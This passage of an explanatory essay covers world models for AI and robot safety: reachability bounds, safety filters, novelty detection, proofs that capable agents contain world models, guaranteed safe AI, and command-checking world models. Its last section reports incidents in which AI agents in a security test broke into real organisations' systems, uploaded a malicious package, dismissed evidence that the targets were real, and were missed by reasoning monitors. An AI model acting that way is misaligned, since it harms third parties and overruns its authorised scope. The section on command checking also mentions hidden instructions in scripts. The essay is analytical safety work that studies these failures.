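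The planner then treats every obstacle as 0.4 m larger on each side. A 1.0 m gap between two cabinets leaves 0.2 m for a point-sized robot, and a 0.7 m gap disappears. A robot half a metre wide needs a gap of at least 1.3 m. Planning at half the speed would cut the bound to 0.1 m and reopen the 0.7 m gap for both robots, but the trip would take longer.

In Herbert and colleagues' simulation, the bound was 0.81 m in each direction, so even a point-sized drone needed gaps wider than 1.62 m. The drone stayed within the bound and avoided every obstacle, including those it discovered on the way. Each round of planning and control took about 25 milliseconds. Most of the computation with the detailed model took place before the flight, when there was plenty of time.

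The bound covers differences between the two models, but it covers differences between the detailed model and the real drone only as far as the designers allowed for them. Herbert and colleagues assumed that wind would shift the drone by at most 0.1 metres per second in each direction, so the guarantee would not hold in stronger wind. If wax on the office floor halved the robot's acceleration, the true bound would rise from 0.4 m to at least 0.8 m, but the planner would still leave a margin of only 0.4 m.

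### Safety filters on learned world models

A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it only if the action would take the agent out of a safe set. One kind, Simplex, switches to a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe another kind that looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the robot is driving too fast near the stairs, such a filter might slow it slightly instead of making it brake hard.

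Both kinds need a description of what is unsafe, but it is hard to write equations for a spilled drink or a toppling tower of blocks. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a learned world model instead. The model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, z, and a classifier learns which lists represent failures. Leaving aside discounting, the filter then learns

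V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

ℓ(z) is the margin between the present state and failure, and z′ is the state the model predicts after action a. V(z) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the robot is in a dead end. The filter blocks any action that would bring V too close to zero. A later version, *AnySafe* (2025), lets a user show the filter an image of what to avoid while the robot is running.

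These filters can fail when the world model makes false predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered one of two forbidden areas. The model predicted that if the car drove into that area, it would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

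They address this by treating high uncertainty as another kind of failure. They train an ensemble of models to predict the next state, and a filter blocks actions for which the predictions differ too much. They report that in simulated and real tests with a robot arm, including a game of Jenga, the filter detected risks early and guided the arm back to familiar situations. They set the limit on how much predictions can differ using only familiar data, so that most familiar actions would pass. This controls false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar dangers the filter will catch.

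Engineers can instead set the threshold using recorded dangerous actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a method that keeps the average chance of accepting a dangerous action below a chosen level. A level of 1% requires at least 99 recorded dangerous actions. The guarantee also assumes that future dangers resemble the recorded ones, so it may not hold under a distribution shift.

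The filter may also have to reject many safe actions, because it can't distinguish situations that the world model has merged. Mootz and colleagues use a task in which a ball has to get past a block. If the model's list of numbers doesn't record where the block is, a safe push and a dangerous one look the same. To measure the problem, they group similar situations and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with a dangerous one. If 30 of 100 safe actions do, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to reject at least those 30 to block every recorded dangerous action.

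One study compared three ways of giving a safety filter the information it needs: training a classifier on top of an existing world model, training the world model itself to predict danger, and training a separate safety network on the same observations. The separate network confused safe and dangerous actions least often. At the same level of protection, its filter also rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. The study tested only one navigation task, but its results suggest that a planner's model can leave out safety details if another model keeps them, although no filter can recover details that the sensors never recorded.

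Separate models may also be less likely to fail together. Wang and colleagues warn that components that share data or representations can have the same faults. If the planner and the filter use the same world model and that model stops tracking an obstacle, both will miss it.

### Keeping plans on familiar ground

A novelty detector works earlier, while the planner is still comparing plans. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, train a second neural network to compress and reconstruct the states in the world model's training data. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a plan has left familiar territory. The planner minimises

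L = L_goal + w Σ L_novelty

L_goal measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, L_novelty is the reconstruction error of each predicted state, and w sets how much novelty counts. Penalizing novelty in this way is a form of pessimism.

They tested the method in simulations of a robot arm that pushes small particles, pushes a rope or moves a cloth. They measured how far the final arrangement was from the goal, averaged over five scenes per task. The table shows how much each weight changed that distance compared with planning without the detector, so a minus sign means a better result:

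| Weight on novelty, w | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

Jing and Boularias's main comparison uses the best weight for each task, which makes the method look slightly better than if they had chosen the weight in advance. A weight of 0.25 still improved all three results. With only five scenes per task, the small gain for particles could be luck. The tests measured task success, not safety.

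The detector checks only the predicted state, so it could miss an error like the one in Seo and colleagues' example, where the false prediction put the car in an ordinary place. This is why Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty about the step from one state to the next.

### When caution gets in the way

Most of these designs need a safe fallback, which may not exist. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path. A fallback can also be dangerous in some conditions. The F-16 system doesn't start its manoeuvre when the aircraft is flying too slowly, so it offers no protection then.

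False alarms can also lead pilots to turn the protection off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch off the F-16 system. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In one study, they asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

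A series of safe actions can still make the task impossible. If the delivery robot avoids every narrow gap, the detours may drain its battery before it reaches the last office. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most filters check only for local dangers such as collisions. It proposes also checking whether each command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget and without entering restricted areas.

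## Could simpler world models make highly capable AI agents safer?

Engineers can easily simplify a world model only if they wrote it or can locate it. A general AI agent built on a large language model often has no separate part that predicts the results of its actions. Its knowledge of the world, which researchers call an implicit world model, is spread through billions of parameters along with its other abilities. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that an agent with only a coarse world model could handle a wide range of long tasks.

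### Capable agents contain accurate models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at enough different multi-step goals, its choices contain an accurate transition model of its environment, whatever the agent's design or training. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch how it starts on them can work out the model.

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often the delivery robot skews when it drives forward from a certain spot. The robot must first turn left or right, then drive forward from that spot 100 times. It succeeds if it turns left and then skews at most r times, or turns right and then skews more than r times. When the true rate is 2%, the chance of skewing at most once is 40%, and at most twice is 68%. A competent robot therefore turns right when r is 1 and left when r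 is 2, and from this switch the experimenter can infer that the rate is about 2 in 100. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals it can handle in one goal, and let δ be the largest share by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The recovered probability P̂ then differs from the true probability P by at most

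√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bet above needs about 200 sub-goals, because each of the 100 attempts involves reaching the spot and then getting a particular result. If δ is 10%, the error in the 2% skew rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points. This limit shrinks as the agent handles longer goals, so even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

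The formula allows much larger errors for rare events, relative to their probability. If the true chance of a fall is 1 in 1,000, the same robot's error could be 0.33 percentage points, over three times the true chance, so it could act as though falls never happen. The robot would have to handle goals with about 4,600 sub-goals to guarantee that its model distinguishes this rate from 1 in 590, the rate at which the edge route stops being worth taking.

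The proof also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent observes them fully, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption excludes dead ends, such as a staircase that the robot can't climb back up. The theorem doesn't extend to short-sighted agents either, since Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step while its choices reveal nothing definite about the transition probabilities. The theorem also doesn't show that a capable agent plans with the model that can be recovered from its choices.

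They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main condition. The recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Two later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average. But as *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out, this line of work generally assumes the agent is told its task and returns a policy, while real agents often have to work out what the task is.

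### What an agent can still leave out

Under these assumptions, an agent that is competent at a broad range of long tasks can't have a transition model that is coarse everywhere. Engineers who want a coarser model have to accept a narrower range of goals or a shorter horizon.

Narrowing the goals does allow a coarser model. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test. Cifuentes adds that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the hidden state of the world at all. This is convenient for efficiency but awkward for safety, because harm to bystanders may be among the things the goals never test. (Coping with changes in the environment is more demanding, since it takes causal knowledge that an agent facing only new goals can sometimes do without.)

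Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a version of the theorem in which an agent that is competent with only some actions must contain an accurate model of those actions, but not necessarily of the rest. The paper also explains why a partial model can help a planner. If a task requires a particular sequence of five actions and there are 50 options at each step, random search takes about 312 million attempts on average. If the partial model narrows the options to five, it takes about 3,100. But the search never succeeds if the model leaves out an action the task requires, so Khetarpal and colleagues recommend trying the omitted actions occasionally.

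They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together, using a language model to predict the result of each move. One version of the planner considered every move, while the other considered only the moves that the language model had first listed as possible. With seven blocks, the restricted planner earned an average reward of 0.21, compared with −0.84 for the unrestricted one, though there were only four runs of each. Both versions used the same language model to make predictions, so the gain probably came more from restricting the search than from coarser predictions.

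Richens and colleagues see their theorem as good news for safety. If capable agents contain accurate world models, people could extract those models and use them to check the agents' plans, and the models would improve as the agents became more capable. At present this works only in tiny environments. A floor plan with 1,000 squares and four actions has 4 million combinations of state, action and next state, and the experimenter would have to ask the agent many questions about each one. Richens and colleagues leave faster methods to future work.

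### Checking plans against a model that includes too much

Another approach is to leave the agent's own model alone and check its actions against a separate one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this for AI systems whose failures could be catastrophic. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
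- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The agent can remain a black box, like the complex controller in a Simplex system, but the approach is meant to cover much more than physical control.

The world model can be incomplete and imprecise, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask that it cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many. If the model's list of possible outcomes includes everything that could really happen, and nothing on the list is harmful, then nothing harmful can happen. This holds even if the list also includes outcomes that could never occur, so the model can be very coarse.

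Suppose the delivery robot shares its corridor with people. An accurate model would predict where each person is going. A coarse one could assume only that people move at up to 2 metres per second, in any direction. From 1 metre per second, the robot takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 m to stop, and a person could cover 0.8 m in that time. Leaving aside reaction time, a robot that brakes whenever someone comes within a metre will therefore always stop before they touch. The coarse model only has to be right about people's top speed, not about what they will do. Someone running at 5 metres per second would break the guarantee.

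This is the opposite of FF-Replan's simplification, because it adds outcomes instead of dropping them and makes the model too pessimistic. The robot will refuse to pass someone in a narrow corridor at full speed, even if they are standing still and reading a notice. (At a quarter of the speed the safe distance falls to about 21 cm, so it could creep past.)

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in roughly this way. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety under all of them. They also rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank near the top. The highest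 rank uses no world model and requires the system to be safe in every possible world. The ranking therefore depends on how far people can trust a model, and adding detail isn't enough to raise a model's rank.

One objection is that nobody has a suitable model of a society or a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They say engineers may not be able to write accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal directly with people, the economy or fragile ecosystems, and that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. Adding more possible outcomes to the model doesn't solve the problem, because if the model allows any new molecule to be poisonous, the verifier will reject every new medicine.

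The first of their three replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens as plans get longer. With an ε of 0.1%, it is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Their second reply is that an AI system must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, and that if it can, accurate enough models must be possible. Richens's theorem gives this some support. But an agent can carry out a plan reliably without modelling the plan's side effects, as the car that soaked pedestrians did. The verifier has to cover those side effects too. People also can't read a model that is inside an AI system.

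The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people examine them. That seems right, but it is a better reason to write the assumptions down than to expect a proof about a whole society.

### Leaving people out of the model

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for more research on AI systems that don't model people. Most work on making advanced AI safe instead has the system learn what people want or approve of. Leaving people out would simplify one part of the world model while keeping the rest as detailed as the task requires.

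Their main reason is that people can check a system's work more reliably if the system has no model of them. Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and the planners reviewing it approve. If the system has no model of people, the planners' approval is fairly independent evidence that the design is good. If it has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that appeals to reviewers but won't work well. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the errors are in the reviewers' judgement.

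They also worry that a system that learns to model humans in detail may be more likely to develop goals of its own, because humans are agents. Another worry is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally.

They concede that the drawbacks are large. A system that knows nothing about people can't fill in what a vague request leaves out, so its users have to specify tasks much more exactly. It would also be less useful for many jobs and might lose out to systems without this restriction. The model can also learn about people indirectly, as a system trained on internet text does, because human-made data contain a great deal of information about the people who made them.

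Richens's theorem suggests another limit. To be good at long tasks that depend on how people respond, such as negotiating a contract, an agent needs a fairly accurate model of those responses. The proposal therefore suits narrower work, such as designing materials or proving theorems. It also conflicts less with guaranteed safe AI than it might seem, because a model that assumes only that people have a top walking speed contains nothing about what impresses them.

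### World models that check commands

Some researchers have trained language models to act as world models for computers, predicting what a command will do so that an agent can check it before running it. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, Qwen-AgentWorld (35 billion parameters) and Meta's Code World Model (32 billion). They ran each of 700 short scripts, designed to be hard to predict, on an isolated computer and compared the results with the models' predictions.

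| | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct exit code (whether the script reported success or an error) | 91% | 77% |
| Exact output correct | 48% | 23% |
| Correct exit code when the script finished normally (612 scripts) | 97% | 88% |
| Correct exit code when it ended in an error (13 scripts) | 31% | 8% |
| Correct exit code when it ran out of time or memory (75 scripts) | 49% | 1% |

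The accuracies in the top row are less impressive than they look. Since 612 of the 700 scripts finished normally, a rule that always predicts success would get 87% of the exit codes right, more than Code World Model and only slightly less than Qwen-AgentWorld. A safety check is most useful for the other 88 scripts, and Qwen-AgentWorld got about 41 of those right and Code World Model about two. Although neither model is simple, both tended to predict success, much as simplified planning models do.

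Imgrund and colleagues divide the errors into those that better training might fix and those that will probably persist. The first group includes losing count in very long outputs and following instructions hidden inside a script. Qwen-AgentWorld already resisted nearly all the hidden instructions.

The persistent errors arise when the script alone doesn't determine the outcome. The outcome may depend on chance, which of several processes finishes first, the installed software version, or the state of a network. In the paper's example, a clean-up script relies on a setting that contains a folder's name. The world model treats the setting as present, as it usually is. On this computer it is missing, so the script deletes system files.

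Running time is the clearest case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can predict, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. When Imgrund and colleagues let scripts written to test this run for up to an hour, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases.

The scripts were meant to be hard, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. They do matter when an attacker is trying to get a harmful command past the check, since only one script has to work. The study also didn't compare these models with coarser ones. But it does recommend stopping any program that exceeds a fixed limit on time or memory, which is much simpler than using a world model and requires no prediction, although stopping a program halfway can leave the computer in a bad state. More generally, Imgrund and colleagues advise engineers to treat the world model as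 untrusted and to put controls around it, including on the real computer.

### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

An agent can also be wrong about what kind of situation it is in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four such incidents. In each, one of Anthropic's Claude models was taking a security test that required it to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and it broke into real organisations' systems.

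In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, largely accepted this explanation and treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment concludes that there was considerable evidence that the surroundings were real, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards dismissing it. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them single pieces of that evidence without the preceding work.

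Anthropic also reran the incident from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So its mistaken view of the situation can't fully explain its behavior, and Anthropic names recklessness as a second problem.

An agent that allowed for the possibility that it was wrong would have behaved differently. Suppose an attack is worth 1 if the target is simulated and −100 if it is real. An agent that is 95% sure the target is simulated should expect about −4 from attacking, and it would have to be more than 99% sure before the attack was worthwhile. The agent can calculate this without modeling the internet in any detail, as long as its model includes the possibility that the target is real and its reward counts the damage.

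Recognising that the target was real wasn't enough either. Claude Opus 4.7 did so, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. The model almost never tested that assumption. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

These incidents don't compare simple world models with complex ones, because all the models involved were large and Anthropic didn't vary how much detail they represented. The incidents do show how an agent's mistaken view of its environment can also mislead its safeguards. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Another set of monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they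 happen, reliably caught these behaviours.
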